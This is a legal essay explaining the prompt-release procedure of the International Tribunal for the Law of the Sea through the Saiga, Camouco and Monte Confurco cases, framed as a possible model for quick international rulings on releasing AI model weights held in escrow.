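# Prompt release of ships at the Law of the Sea Tribunal as a model for fast rulings on escrowed AI weights

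## How Article 292 works, and why it matters for AI weights held in escrow

Prompt release is a procedure under a 1982 law of the sea treaty by which a State can get back a ship that another State has detained. An international court rules on the release in about a month, and its ruling binds both States. Meanwhile, the detaining State's courts continue with the case about what the ship did. A similar problem could arise between States over artificial intelligence. Suppose State A has promised State B access to an AI model run by a company in State A, and a third party holds a copy of the model, which it must hand over if State A wrongly cuts State B off. Access then stops, and State B claims the copy. State A replies that the stoppage is a technical fault, or that it lawfully suspended the service because State B broke the terms of use. Someone has to decide whether State B gets the copy,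 and do so early enough for the decision to be useful to State B.

The copy consists of the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that the developer set by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Most users have only *hosted access*, which means they send requests to computers controlled by someone else, who can cut them off. Here, State A is the *provider State* and State B is the *beneficiary State*. The beneficiary State has only hosted access unless the guarantee is triggered.

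The guarantee is a *weight escrow*. Escrow is an old commercial device in which two parties who do not fully trust each other leave something valuable with a third, who hands it over only if a stated event occurs. With weights, the third party is the *custodian* and the event is the *release trigger*. A wrongful cutoff of access is an obvious trigger. The custodian can observe that the model has stopped answering, but whether the provider State had the right to stop it is a legal question, possibly a hard one, and a full international case on it can take years. Waiting for the outcome would leave the beneficiary State without the model all that time. But if the custodian releases the weights on the beneficiary State's word and that word is wrong, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

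So the arrangement needs someone with authority to rule quickly on the handover alone and leave the larger dispute for later. Article 292 of the 1982 treaty gives a court or tribunal that authority over detained ships. Nothing in the treaty applies to AI models, so the ship cases can guide decisions about weights only by analogy. The analogy fails in places. For example, a State cannot recall a file the way it can arrest a ship a second time.

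### The bargain over arrested ships

The treaty is the United Nations (1982) Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which has been in force since 16 November 1994 and has 172 parties. Under it, a coastal State's powers weaken with distance from the shore. The State is sovereign in its territorial sea, which may be at most 12 nautical miles wide. Beyond that lies the *exclusive economic zone* (EEZ), which can extend to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The opening articles of Part V, *Exclusive Economic Zone*, give the coastal State sovereign rights over the zone's natural resources, including fish, but not ownership of its waters. They leave other States rights and freedoms there, including the freedom to sail through.

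A ship has the nationality of the State that registers it, which is called its *flag State*. When a trawler from one State fishes in the EEZ of another, the coastal State has a claim on it because of the fish, and the flag State has a claim because the ship has its nationality.

The IMCS Network's *Article 73 Handbook*, a guide to maritime enforcement, lists what a coastal State may do to a foreign ship under Article 73(1) of the Convention to enforce its fisheries laws: board it, inspect it, arrest it and take it to court. Under paragraph 2, the State must promptly release an arrested ship and its crew once somebody posts a *reasonable bond* or other security. The bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that stands in for the ship, so the domestic court can still collect a fine after the ship has sailed, and the owner gets back an asset that earns nothing in port. A ship that plainly fished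 illegally has the same claim to release on bond as one that did not, although the gravity of the charge affects the size of the bond, as the Camouco, Monte Confurco and Volga cases show.

The other two paragraphs protect the crew and the flag State. Unless the States concerned have agreed otherwise, the coastal State may not imprison anyone for a fisheries offence, and it may not inflict corporal punishment. It must also tell the flag State promptly about the arrest and any penalty, so that the flag State can respond.

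Two provisions on pollution set much the same terms. Under Article 226(1)(b), a State that has investigated a foreign ship and found signs of a pollution offence must release it promptly, subject to reasonable procedures such as posting a bond. Under Article 220(7), a coastal State that has detained a ship over pollution must let it proceed once appropriate procedures have secured a bond or other financial guarantee.

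According to one opinion in the Tribunal's first case, ITLOS (1997), a detention under Article 73 can clearly lead to an application under Article 292. The pollution provisions work the same way. Lawyers disagree about whether the procedure also covers detentions that the Convention forbids regardless of any bond, such as the arrest of a ship after a collision on the high seas by a State other than its flag State. The kind of offence also matters. In the *Louisa* case, which was not a prompt release application, the Tribunal held that Article 73 did not help a flag State whose ship the coastal State was holding over alleged arms and cultural-heritage offences.

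### Why the negotiators wanted a separate procedure

A duty to release ships promptly does little good if the only way to enforce it is an ordinary lawsuit. Several delegations made that complaint at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which negotiated the Convention between 1973 and 1982. In 1976 delegates said that a long detention of a tanker would be extremely costly, and that a fisherman would lose heavily if his boat sat in port for much of the fishing season. A ruling in an ordinary lawsuit might come two years later, too late to prevent these losses.

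There was also a political reason. *Prompt release obligation in the jurisprudence of the International Tribunal* reports the view that shipping nations got Article 292's fast remedy in return for the Convention extending coastal States' jurisdiction far beyond their territorial seas. If so, this exchange may help to explain why so many governments accepted a court's compulsory power over something as sensitive as ships in their own harbours.

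By November 1976 the President of the Conference had drafted Article 14 of the United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text (part IV)* (1976), which he offered only as a basis for further negotiation. It already had most of the final design: a ruling on release alone, no effect on the domestic case, and prompt compliance once the security was posted. Short but important changes later gave the two States a fixed period in which to agree on a court and let the flag State choose who applies on its behalf, including a private lawyer. The draft had allowed only a diplomatic or consular officer to do so.

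The remaining change is easy to miss. The draft applied where the authorities "have failed to comply" with the duty to release. The final article applies where "it is alleged" that they have not complied. On the draft's wording, a detaining State could have argued that the court had no power over the case until the flag State had proved the failure, and the two sides could have spent weeks on that point before anyone reached the question of release. Under the final wording an allegation is enough to open the case, and the court then decides whether the allegation is well-founded. (How much proof that takes was one of the issues in the *Saiga* case of 1997.)

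### Article 292, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets the conditions and determines which court hears the case. Both States must be parties to the Convention, one must have detained a ship that flies the other's flag, and the flag State must allege a breach of the duty to release on reasonable security. The two States have 10 days to agree on a court. This period starts at the detention, so the detaining State gains nothing by delaying its decision on a bond. If the States do not agree, the flag State may go either to a court that the detaining State has accepted under Article 287, the Convention's general article on choosing a forum, or to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, or the Tribunal), a standing court of 21 judges in Hamburg. The flag State does not have to try the detaining State's courts first, and the article sets no deadline for applying.

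The fallback to a standing court is unusual within the Convention. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, a State in an ordinary dispute may choose between ITLOS, the International Court of Justice, and two kinds of arbitration, and a State that expresses no preference gets arbitration. But an arbitral tribunal does not exist until somebody appoints its members, so prompt release cases go to judges already in office to spare a detained crew that wait.

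ITLOS's *A Guide to Proceedings before the International Tribunal* (2021) describes the Tribunal's power over prompt-release cases as *compulsory jurisdiction*. A State consents to it by joining the Convention, so a State that detains a ship cannot block the case by withholding consent, even if it has never chosen ITLOS for any other dispute. Without a separate declaration, the Tribunal otherwise has such jurisdiction only over disputes about deep-seabed mining and requests for urgent interim orders before an arbitral tribunal is in place. Some governments also recognised the prompt-release jurisdiction explicitly. ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 287* includes one from the Byelorussian Soviet Socialist Republic, now Belarus, which chose a special arbitral tribunal for disputes about fisheries, navigation and the marine environment but recognised ITLOS for the release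 of detained ships and crews.

In practice, flag States have taken every application so far to ITLOS. Trevisanut (2017), in *Twenty Years of Prompt Release of Vessels*, regards the procedure as unique among international courts in how it works and what it is for, and adds that a prompt release case need not arise from a dispute between the two States. They may have no disagreement about the law of the sea, but one is holding the other's ship and the bond is too high or has not been set.

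Under paragraph 2, only the flag State, or someone acting on its behalf, may apply for a ship's release. The shipowner, the crew and the crew's home governments cannot apply in their own names, so there is no case if the flag State is indifferent. The Tribunal's Rules make this a little easier by letting a State notify the Tribunal at any time, even long before an arrest, which of its authorities can authorise applicants, whom they have authorised, and which office should receive notice of an application and by what means. Anyone applying on the State's behalf must then show the authorisation and certify that the flag State has a copy of all the papers. A flag State that has notified the Tribunal early can leave nearly all of the urgent work to a lawyer.

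Paragraph 3 makes the speed possible by limiting what the court decides. The court must deal with the application "without delay" and "only with the question of release", without prejudice to the *merits*, meaning the underlying case against the ship, its owner or its crew in the domestic courts. The Tribunal does not decide whether the ship fished illegally, whether the boarding party used too much force or whether the coastal State's fisheries law is valid, so a flag State that wins has not shown that its ship was innocent. Nor does the Tribunal sit as a court of appeal over the judge who set the bond. It can look at the facts only to assess the bond, which requires some idea of the offence and the penalties. A coastal State therefore cannot defend a detention by showing that the ship was guilty.

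Under Article 292(3), the detaining authorities may still release the ship at any time, so a State that expects to lose can do so before the hearing.

Under paragraph 4, once the security set by the court is posted, the detaining State must comply promptly with the decision. The Convention does not define "promptly", but the procedure allows 10 days for choosing a court and about a month for a ruling, which suggests days or weeks rather than months. The article sets no penalty for a State that does not comply. Because the ship is in that State's port, it can leave only if the State's own officials let it.

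### From filing to judgment

The Convention leaves the court to decide what "without delay" means. The Tribunal did so in Articles 110 to 114 of its Rules, which it adopted in October 1997 and has amended six times since. The latest version listed in the Tribunal's *Basic Texts and Documents* is from 25 March 2021.

Under the current Rules (ITLOS, 2021), a case begins with a short application that states the facts and legal grounds, with supporting documents attached. The facts are ones a shipowner can readily supply: where and when the ship was arrested, where the ship and crew are now, the ship's tonnage and cargo capacity, anything else that bears on its value, and what bond the detaining State has demanded. The Registrar, who runs the Tribunal's administration, sends that State a copy at once. The Tribunal must give the application priority over all other business except pending requests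 for interim orders, which it must also handle without delay.

The Tribunal then schedules a hearing for the earliest possible date within 15 days, counting from the first working day after it receives the application. The detaining State may file a written response, with documents, up to 96 hours before the hearing. There is no second round of written argument, but the judges may ask for more information at any time. Each side normally has one day at the hearing. The judges must read their judgment in public no later than 14 days after the hearing closes, and it binds both States from the day it is read.

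A five-judge Chamber of Summary Procedure hears the case instead of the full Tribunal if the applicant requests it and the detaining State agrees within five days of receiving notice.

The limits were originally tighter. In ITLOS's *Two Articles of the Rules of the Tribunal Amended* (2001), the Tribunal announced that it had lengthened them in the light of its experience with the first cases:

| Step | 1997 Rules | Since March 2001 |
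|---|---|---|
| Detaining State's written response | no later than 24 hours before the hearing | no later than 96 hours before the hearing |
| Hearing | within 10 days of receiving the application | within 15 days, counted from the first working day after receipt |
| Judgment | within 10 days of the end of the hearing | within 14 days of the end of the hearing |

The new rule was meant to give the respondent slightly more time to write its response, the applicant more time to read it before speaking, and the judges more time to deliberate and draft. The second reason seems the strongest, because under the old rule a detaining State could submit its whole written case the day before the hearing, leaving the flag State's lawyers one night to answer it.

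The Tribunal's present time limits are slower than those of 1997. Assuming a two-day hearing, the 1997 limits put the judgment no more than 21 days after the filing. The present limits allow 30 days for an application that arrives on a Monday and 32 for one that arrives on a Friday, public holidays aside. The Tribunal's Guide gives the maximum as four weeks in one passage and approximately one month in another, and the second figure is closer to what the Rules permit. These periods exclude the 10 days for agreeing on a court. A flag State that applies as soon as those 10 days have passed can therefore expect a ruling within about six weeks of the arrest, after which somebody still has to raise the money and post it.

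### The judgment and the money

Under the Rules, the judges first decide whether the allegation is well-founded, meaning that the detaining State has failed in its duty to release on reasonable security. If it is, they set the amount, nature and form of the security themselves. This saves a good deal of time, because a court that could only strike down an excessive bond would have to send the parties back to the detaining State for a new figure, and might then have to hear a complaint about that one too.

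Somebody must also hold the security while the domestic case continues. If the States cannot agree who, the Tribunal chooses between the detaining State and its own Registrar. If the Registrar holds the bond, he or she keeps it until the domestic courts have finished, then gives the detaining State as much as the final judgment requires and returns the rest to the party at whose request the bond was issued. This is in effect an escrow. The Registrar's job is much easier than that of a custodian of weights would be, because the money is released on a final judgment against the ship, its owner or its crew, and the Registrar can read the sum from it.

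## The M/V Saiga, 1997: a first judgment in 21 days, and a slow release

The Tribunal's first case was an application for prompt release, filed only weeks after the judges adopted their Rules. The ship was the *Saiga*, an oil tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa (*bunkering*). Its flag State was Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and the detaining State was Guinea. A Cypriot company owned the tanker, a Scottish company managed it, a Swiss company had chartered it, and the captain and crew were Ukrainian.

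### From the arrest to the judgment

ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999), the later judgment on the merits, gives the fullest account of the facts. On 27 October 1997 the *Saiga* spent about ten hours supplying gas oil to three fishing vessels, some 22 nautical miles from Guinea's island of Alcatraz. Guinea had licensed all three to fish in its EEZ. The tanker then sailed south and by the next morning was drifting beyond the southern limit of the zone, waiting for more customers. At about nine o'clock on 28 October a Guinean patrol boat attacked it. Officers fired as they boarded, severely injuring two people, and took the ship to the port of Conakry. Between 10 and 12 November the Guinean authorities unloaded its cargo of 4,941 tonnes of gas oil.

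Guinea did not ask for a bond. On 11 November a London law firm acting for Saint Vincent, the flag State, faxed Guinea's foreign minister to demand the ship's release, and he did not reply. The firm filed the application two days later, also by fax. The papers authorizing it to act for Saint Vincent reached the Registrar on 18 November. Guinea challenged the firm's authority, but the judges accepted the papers.

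The Tribunal's President fixed the hearing for 21 November. On the 20th, Guinea's justice minister asked for a postponement because he was having trouble getting documents. The judges opened the hearing on the 21st and immediately adjourned it to the 27th, which met their ten-day limit for starting and gave Guinea six more days. Guinea filed its written response on the 26th, the hearing ended on the 28th, and the judges delivered their judgment on 4 December. The procedure took "exactly three weeks", according to the ITLOS press release *Hearings Concluded in the M/V "SAIGA" Case* (1997). *A Prompt but Controversial Decision for Prompt Release*, a comment in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, praised the speed but regretted that the Tribunal's first judgment split the judges 12 to 9.

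### Was refuelling a fishing boat a fisheries matter?

Saint Vincent relied mainly on Article 73, the fisheries provision, but the *Saiga* had caught no fish. Guinea said that it had arrested the tanker for smuggling, because its fuel sales broke Guinean customs laws. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Park, Nelson, Chandrasekhara Rao, Vukas and Ndiaye* (1997) noted Guinea's claim that customs duties on petroleum products brought in 37 per cent of its national revenue. If the arrest was for smuggling, Article 73 did not apply and the Tribunal probably could not order the ship's release.

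This put both States in an odd position. Saint Vincent had to argue that a coastal State may regulate bunkering, even though its own ship was in that business. Its counsel reasoned that a small boat that can refuel at sea stays out longer and catches more, so controls on refuelling can protect fish stocks. Guinea wanted to control bunkering but had to deny that its controls had anything to do with fish.

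As a fallback, Saint Vincent argued that Article 292 should cover any arrest that breaks international law. It would be strange, it said, if the procedure helped ships that a State may lawfully detain but not ships that it has no right to detain. The majority did not rule on this argument because it found that Article 73 was enough.

In *The M/V "SAIGA" Case* (1997), the ITLOS majority first set the standard for assessing the allegations. It would ask whether they were "arguable or are of a sufficiently plausible character", and would not require proof, because time was short and an international court might later hear the full merits. The judges therefore ought to say as little as possible about the merits at this stage. Guinea's own courts would also remain free to disagree with the Tribunal's findings of fact or law.

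The majority then asked whether rules on refuelling fishing boats count as rules on fishing. One can argue that they do, because refuelling is ancillary to whatever the refuelled ship is doing. In support, a 1989 treaty on driftnets in the South Pacific defines driftnet fishing to include helping to supply the boats with fuel, and Sierra Leone and Morocco routinely authorise the refuelling of fishing vessels offshore. One can also argue that refuelling is a separate activity covered by the freedom of navigation, and that it is not on the Convention's list of subjects for fisheries laws. The judges did not choose between these views, because it was enough that the first was arguable.

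Guinea's remaining argument was that it was enforcing customs law. The majority found that Guinea's 1995 fishing code defines fishing to include supplying fishing vessels at sea, and that the fuel law under which Guinea had charged the captain has a separate article on fishing boats that refuel by unauthorised means. In their report of the arrest, the customs officers cited Article 40 of Guinea's Maritime Code, which sets out the country's rights in its EEZ, and called the tanker's presence in the zone illicit. The majority therefore concluded that, for the purposes of this case, it could treat the arrest as a fisheries matter even though Guinea called it customs enforcement.

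The Tribunal preferred the fisheries label because it held that it must choose a classification that does not imply a violation of international law. A coastal State can enforce its customs laws in its *contiguous zone*, which reaches 24 nautical miles from the shore. It may arrest a ship further out after a *hot pursuit*, but the chase has to start while the ship is still inside the zone and continue without a break. Guinea's patrol boats first picked up the *Saiga* on radar at four in the morning on 28 October, a full day after the refuelling began, when the tanker had already left the zone. The customs label therefore implied that Guinea had broken international law from the start, while the fisheries label let the judges assume that Guinea had believed it was acting within its rights.

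### No bond before the application

Guinea had another objection. Article 73 requires release "upon the posting" of a bond, and nobody had posted or even offered one.

The Tribunal replied that a flag State can apply before a bond has been posted, because posting the bond is part of the duty it is asking the Tribunal to enforce. A detaining State can breach that duty without anyone having posted money, for instance if its law does not provide for a bond, if it has rejected one, or if the flag State alleges that the sum demanded is unreasonable. Guinea had not notified Saint Vincent of the arrest and had refused to discuss a bond, and the 10 days for agreeing on a court had passed, so the judges did not hold the missing bond against Saint Vincent. This seems clearly right, because otherwise a State could prevent any application by never naming a sum. None of the four dissenting opinions defends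 Guinea on this point.

Saint Vincent wanted the ship released for no bond or a symbolic one. The judges refused, because security is part of what makes the procedure fair to the detaining State. They counted the gas oil that Guinea had already unloaded as part of the security and added US$400,000, which Saint Vincent was to provide as a letter of credit or bank guarantee unless the two States agreed on another form. By Saint Vincent's figures, the cargo was worth about US$1 million and the ship was insured for about US$1.5 million, so the total security was close to the ship's insured value. Using the oil was sensible, because Guinea already held it and pumping it back aboard would have been difficult. But ITLOS did not show how it calculated the US$400,000, and it set out the factors for a reasonable bond only in the *Camouco* and later cases.

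### The nine dissenters

All the judges agreed that the Tribunal had jurisdiction, but nine of the 21, including the President and the Vice-President, voted against the rest of the judgment. They wrote four opinions, which overlap a good deal. They objected mainly to the standard of proof and to what it had allowed the majority to do.

The Tribunal's Rules require an allegation to be well-founded, and an allegation can be plausible without meeting that test. Anderson (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Anderson*, traced the majority's phrase to the *Ambatielos* case of 1953, where the International Court of Justice had used it to distinguish its own role from that of a separate arbitration commission. He pointed out that prompt release had no such commission, so the usual standard should apply. Mensah (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Mensah*, agreed, because these proceedings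 settle the question of release for good and leave no later stage for applying a stricter test. Wolfrum and Yamamoto (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wolfrum and Judge Yamamoto*, feared that the low standard would turn an Article 292 application into something like a request for *provisional measures*, the interim orders a court makes to protect both sides' rights until it decides the merits.

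In their view, it also let the applicant classify the detaining State's actions. A State should normally classify its own laws and actions, and the Tribunal should question that classification only in very exceptional cases. Mensah gave two examples, one where the State's stated reasons plainly contradict the facts and one where there is clear evidence of bad faith.

Mensah found neither here. Guinea has a fisheries ministry with its own enforcement officers, but customs and navy officials had arrested the *Saiga*, and no fisheries official had taken part in the case since. Article 40 of the Maritime Code creates no offence, so the captain could not have violated it. Mensah thought the officers had cited it only to show where the alleged offences took place. Neither State had cited the 1995 fishing code. Park and colleagues noted that Saint Vincent's own counsel had told the judges that Guinea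 seemed to have no specific legislation on bunkering ships. Park and colleagues also rejected the idea that treating the case as a fisheries matter helped Guinea, since the judges could not be "better custodians of Guinean interests than Guinea itself". Mensah found it ironic that the majority's only ground for ruling against Guinea was the justification it had offered on Guinea's behalf.

Anderson also worried that if the Tribunal treated a smuggling case as a fisheries case and freed the accused on a bond, the trial might never happen. Courts often refuse bail to suspected smugglers and may imprison those they convict, whereas Article 73 generally rules out prison for fisheries offences.

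The majority's brief answer to the charge of relabelling is that each side in such a case describes the law in the way that suits it, and the Tribunal cannot rely solely on either description. This has some merit, because if the detaining State's label settled the matter, a State could charge every foreign trawler with a customs offence and never face an application under Article 292. Mensah's two exceptions would cover blatant cases, but bad faith is hard to prove in a two-day hearing, and a State may use the wrong label out of habit rather than in bad faith.

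On the standard of proof, though, the dissenters have the better argument. The fact that another court might later decide whether the arrest was lawful does not justify accepting weaker proof on release, because no court would review the release decision. A low standard is easier to defend for a hard question of law, such as whether bunkering counts as fishing, than for a question of fact, such as which law Guinea was enforcing. The evidence pointed to customs law, and the captain's later convictions supported the dissenters on this. On 17 December 1997 a court in Conakry convicted him of contraband, fraud and tax evasion, and in February 1998 the appeal court found him guilty of illegally importing, buying and selling fuel. Neither court convicted him of a fisheries offence.

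The majority also seems to have been mistaken about the hearing. One reason it gave for distrusting the customs explanation was that Guinea had raised the contiguous zone and hot pursuit only at the final stage of the oral proceedings. But Mensah quoted a member of Guinea's delegation who raised the contiguous zone in his first sentence on the first day.

### Eighty days from guarantee to release

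Guinea's representative received a US$400,000 guarantee from the bank Crédit Suisse on 10 December, six days after the judgment. The bank sent a clarification the next day. Guinea still kept the ship, and later told the Tribunal that the guarantee was not "reasonable". The judges had specified the amount of the security and the type of document required, but not its wording, so the two States could still dispute it.

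Meanwhile, in the domestic case, the Conakry court convicted the captain on 17 December. It fined him about 15.4 billion Guinean francs and ordered the ship and cargo confiscated to guarantee payment. The confiscation order conflicted with the international order requiring Guinea to release the ship.

Saint Vincent began an arbitration against Guinea over the whole affair on 22 December, and on 13 January 1998 it asked the Tribunal for provisional measures, including the ship's release. Guinea replied that the Tribunal's earlier judgment against it had linked Guinea's laws to its rights over living resources, and that under Article 297 of the Convention a coastal State need not accept compulsory procedures for disputes about those rights. The majority had adopted the fisheries classification only for the purposes of the first case, but within two months Guinea was using it to try to block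 the second. The judges were not persuaded at that stage, and Guinea later dropped the point.

On 20 February the two States agreed to transfer the arbitration to the Tribunal. The hearing on provisional measures took place on 23 and 24 February, and Guinea released the *Saiga* on the 28th. The release document stated that Guinea was carrying out the judgment of 4 December. The timing suggests that the prospect of a second order helped, but that is a guess.

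Guinea had detained the ship for 123 days. Saint Vincent applied to the Tribunal after 16 days, the Tribunal took 21 more to deal with the application, and the guarantee reached Guinea's representative 6 days later. Guinea then held the ship for another 80 days. Most of the crew had left Conakry in small groups by mid-January, but the captain and six others stayed until the end.

On 11 March, in ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1998), the judges unanimously ordered Guinea not to take or enforce any measure against the ship, its crew or its owners over the incident until the final judgment. They no longer needed to order the ship's release. Article 292 could not have prevented such measures, because it does not affect the domestic case.

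In their dissents, Wolfrum and Yamamoto had argued that flag States did not need a wide reading of Article 292, because a State could seek a ship's release through provisional measures just as quickly, and perhaps without a bond. In this second round, provisional measures took 57 days from request to order, against 21 for prompt release. The comparison is not quite fair, since the States exchanged more written argument in the second round, but it suggests that provisional measures are slower in practice.

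### The full case, nineteen months later

The Tribunal gave judgment on the merits on 1 July 1999. Saint Vincent had asked it to find that Guinea broke the Convention by holding the ship after receiving the bond. The Tribunal held that a release 80 days after the bond was posted "cannot be considered as a prompt release", but rejected the claim by 17 votes to 3 because several factors had contributed to the delay and not all of them were Guinea's fault.

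The judgment does not name the factors. Judge Edward Laing pointed to some, including disagreement about how to carry out the 1997 judgment, problems with translation and communication, the travel of the States' representatives and the novelty of the procedure. These could explain some weeks of delay, but it is harder to see how they explain 80 days. The judges did not work out how much of the delay Guinea caused. A later detaining State would learn from this ruling that 80 days is too long, but not how much delay would put it in breach.

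Saint Vincent won almost completely on the arrest. The judges found by 18 votes to 2 that Guinea had violated its rights by arresting the ship, prosecuting the captain and confiscating the cargo, that the chase did not meet the conditions for hot pursuit, and that the officers had used excessive force. They awarded US$2,123,357 plus interest, including US$875,256 for the gas oil and US$650,250 for lost charter hire. They also told Guinea to return the bank guarantee, so Saint Vincent's side was to recover both parts of the security.

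Eight of the nine judges who dissented in 1997 took part in this judgment, and seven of them voted that the arrest was unlawful. They had dissented over the limits of Article 292, and Anderson had said then that his vote expressed no view of the merits. The early release deprived Guinea of nothing it had a right to keep. That does not show that the "arguable or sufficiently plausible" standard was sound, because the majority had used it to treat the arrest as a fisheries case without deciding whether the arrest was lawful.

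The slower case also brought out a fact that nobody had raised in the first. Saint Vincent had registered the *Saiga* only provisionally, with a certificate that expired on 12 September 1997, and it issued the permanent one on 28 November, the last day of the prompt release hearing. The ship therefore had no current certificate on the day of the arrest, and only the flag State can apply under Article 292. In 1997 Guinea had 13 days between the filing of the application and its written response, and it never contested the flag. It did so in the full case, and the judges rejected the objection by 18 votes to 2. Mensah, the Tribunal's President, voted with the majority, but in *Separate Opinion of President Mensah* he expressed "serious doubts" about the registration and largely agreed with the two dissenters that the ship was not entitled to fly Saint Vincent's flag on the day of the arrest.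 The first case might have gone differently if Guinea had noticed the lapse in time.

The merits case took 556 days from the start of the arbitration, more than 26 times as long as the prompt release case, even though both States had agreed on a timetable. They exchanged two rounds of written argument, with some extensions, and the judges held 18 public sittings in March 1999. If its release had depended on that judgment, the *Saiga* would have spent twenty months in Conakry instead of four.

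## Camouco, Monte Confurco and Volga, 2000 to 2002: what security and what conditions may be demanded

The Tribunal never explained how it arrived at the *Saiga* bond. In three later cases the size of the bond was the main issue, because the detaining State had already set one and the flag State thought it too high. The French navy arrested the *Camouco* and the *Monte Confurco*, and the Australian navy arrested the *Volga*, all near remote islands in the Southern Ocean. The three ships were longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, and were carrying Patagonian toothfish, a deep-water species. Neither France nor Australia contested the Tribunal's jurisdiction or denied that it was enforcing fisheries law, so the judges could turn almost immediately to the amount of the bond. Each case took 21 days from application to judgment, the same as the *Saiga* case.

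### The Camouco: from 20 million francs to 8 million

According to ITLOS's *The "Camouco" Case* (2000), the French frigate *Floréal* boarded the Panamanian ship *Camouco* on 28 September 1999 in the EEZ of the Crozet Islands, 160 nautical miles inside its northern edge. French officers reported that they had seen it paying out a longline two hours earlier, and that its crew had thrown 48 bags overboard as it moved away. They recovered one bag and found 34 kilograms of fresh toothfish in it. The master said that he was only crossing the zone, that he had caught the frozen fish in his hold elsewhere, and that the bags contained garbage.

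The navy took the ship to Réunion, where officials valued it at 20 million French francs and its catch at 380,000. They asked the local court for a bond of at least 15 million. On 8 October the court set it at 20 million, in cash, certified cheque or bank draft. The owner asked for a lower bond on 22 October. The court refused on 14 December, adding that a judge need not explain how he sets a bond, and the owner appealed.

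Panama applied to the Tribunal on 17 January 2000, 111 days after the arrest. It first proposed no bond, or at most 100,000 francs. By the end of the hearing it had raised its offer to 1.3 million, less 350,000 for the cargo that France had seized. France wanted at least 20 million.

### Why the owner need not finish with the local courts first

France argued that Panama could not claim the matter was urgent after waiting so long to apply. The judges rejected this because Article 292 sets no deadline for applications, and a late application from a flag State is still a request for prompt release.

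France also objected that the owner's pending appeal sought exactly what Panama was seeking in Hamburg. International law often requires a private party to *exhaust local remedies*, which means pursuing its claim as far as it can in the courts of the State it complains about before its government takes the claim to an international court. Article 295 of the Convention contains this rule. France conceded that a flag State need not strictly comply with it under Article 292, but maintained that the pending appeal made the application inadmissible.

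The judges held that it was "not logical" to read a requirement to exhaust local remedies, or anything like it, into Article 292, which provides "an independent remedy and not an appeal against a decision of a national court". Such a requirement would defeat the purpose of the procedure, since a flag State can apply so soon after an arrest that the owner would rarely have finished with the local courts.

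This seems right. In the *Camouco* case, the French court took 53 days to reject the owner's request for a lower bond, and that was only the first instance. The disadvantage is that two courts can be working on the same detention at once. In the *Volga* case, an Australian court changed the bail terms of the ship's officers while the Tribunal was deliberating. The Tribunal asked both States for comments within a day and took the change into account.

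Panama also complained that France had notified it late and that France's treatment of the master amounted to unlawful detention. The judges refused to rule on either complaint, because a flag State can use Article 292 to enforce only the paragraph of Article 73 on release. They added that late notice may affect a flag State's ability to apply in time.

### The factors, and an unexplained figure

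The judges asked whether Panama's allegation was well-founded and did not repeat the looser standard of proof from the *Saiga* case. To decide whether the French bond was reasonable, they listed the factors they considered relevant:

- the gravity of the alleged offences
- the penalties that the detaining State has imposed or could impose under its law
- the value of the ship and of the seized cargo
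- the amount and form of the bond that the detaining State has demanded

The Tribunal found little support for France's figures. France said that the fines could exceed 30 million francs, including 5 million for the master and up to five times that for the company that owned the ship, but nobody had charged the company. No evidence supported the official valuation of the ship at 20 million francs. Panama offered expert testimony that replacing the ship would cost 3,717,571 francs, and France did not challenge it.

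The judges set the bond at 8 million francs, which ITLOS's press release *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in the "Camouco" Case* (2000) puts at about US$1.2 million. They voted 19 to 2 for release but only 15 to 6 for the amount, and they did not explain how they reached 8 million. They may have added the ship's replacement value to the maximum fine on the master, which gives 8.7 million, and then subtracted the value of the seized catch, which leaves 8.3 million. This is a guess, since other combinations would come about as close.

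The judges took more care over the form of the security than they had in the *Saiga* case, where Guinea had disputed the wording of the guarantee. They ordered a bank guarantee instead of cash and set out what it should state. The bank would issue it in return for the release of the ship and its master, and would pay up to 8 million francs once France sent a written demand with a certified copy of a final judgment or a settlement. Panama wanted the Tribunal to hold the guarantee, but the Rules then required both States to agree, so France was to hold it. Ten months later the judges remarked that the arrangement had caused no difficulty.

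The release order also covered the master. France had taken his passport, so he could not leave Réunion, though it had not jailed him.

### The Monte Confurco: one bond worked through

According to ITLOS's *The "Monte Confurco" Case* (2000), the *Floréal* boarded the *Monte Confurco* on 8 November 2000 in the EEZ of the Kerguelen Islands, with 158 tonnes of toothfish aboard. The master had not announced his arrival in the zone or declared his catch, as French law required. Seychelles said his fax machine had broken down, though the ship also had a radio-telephone and a satellite telephone. On 22 November a court on Réunion set the bond at 56.4 million francs. Five days later Seychelles applied to the Tribunal, represented by the two lawyers who had argued for Panama, and the judges ruled on 18 December.

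One can reconstruct most of the French figure. French law set a maximum fine of 1 million francs, plus 500,000 for every tonne of illegally caught fish beyond the first two:

maximum fine = 1,000,000 + 500,000 × (tonnes − 2)

For 158 tonnes this gives 79 million francs. A surveyor had valued the ship, which the court could confiscate, at 15 million. The court also wanted 1 million to ensure that the master appeared for trial and 400,000 for damage. The total is 95.4 million, the bond that the maritime officials had requested.

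The court did not go that far. It set 55 million for the fines and the ship together, and the Tribunal inferred that the court had assumed about half the fish on board were caught illegally. The maximum fine for 79 tonnes is 39.5 million, and adding the ship makes 54.5 million, which is close to the court's figure. Another 1.4 million for the master's appearance and the damage brings the total to 56.4 million.

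Seychelles proposed 2.2 million, made up of 200,000 for the failure to announce the ship and 2 million for an illegal catch of 4 tonnes, which it said was the worst case. The formula also gives 2 million for 4 tonnes, so both sides seem to have used the same scale. More than two thirds of the gap between their figures came from how many tonnes each assumed the ship had caught in French waters. Most of the rest was the value of the ship, which Seychelles left out.

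How much the ship had caught in French waters was for the French criminal court to decide, but the Tribunal's judges held that they could examine the question as far as needed to assess the bond, because "reasonableness cannot be determined in isolation from facts". The need for speed also limited how much evidence they could take.

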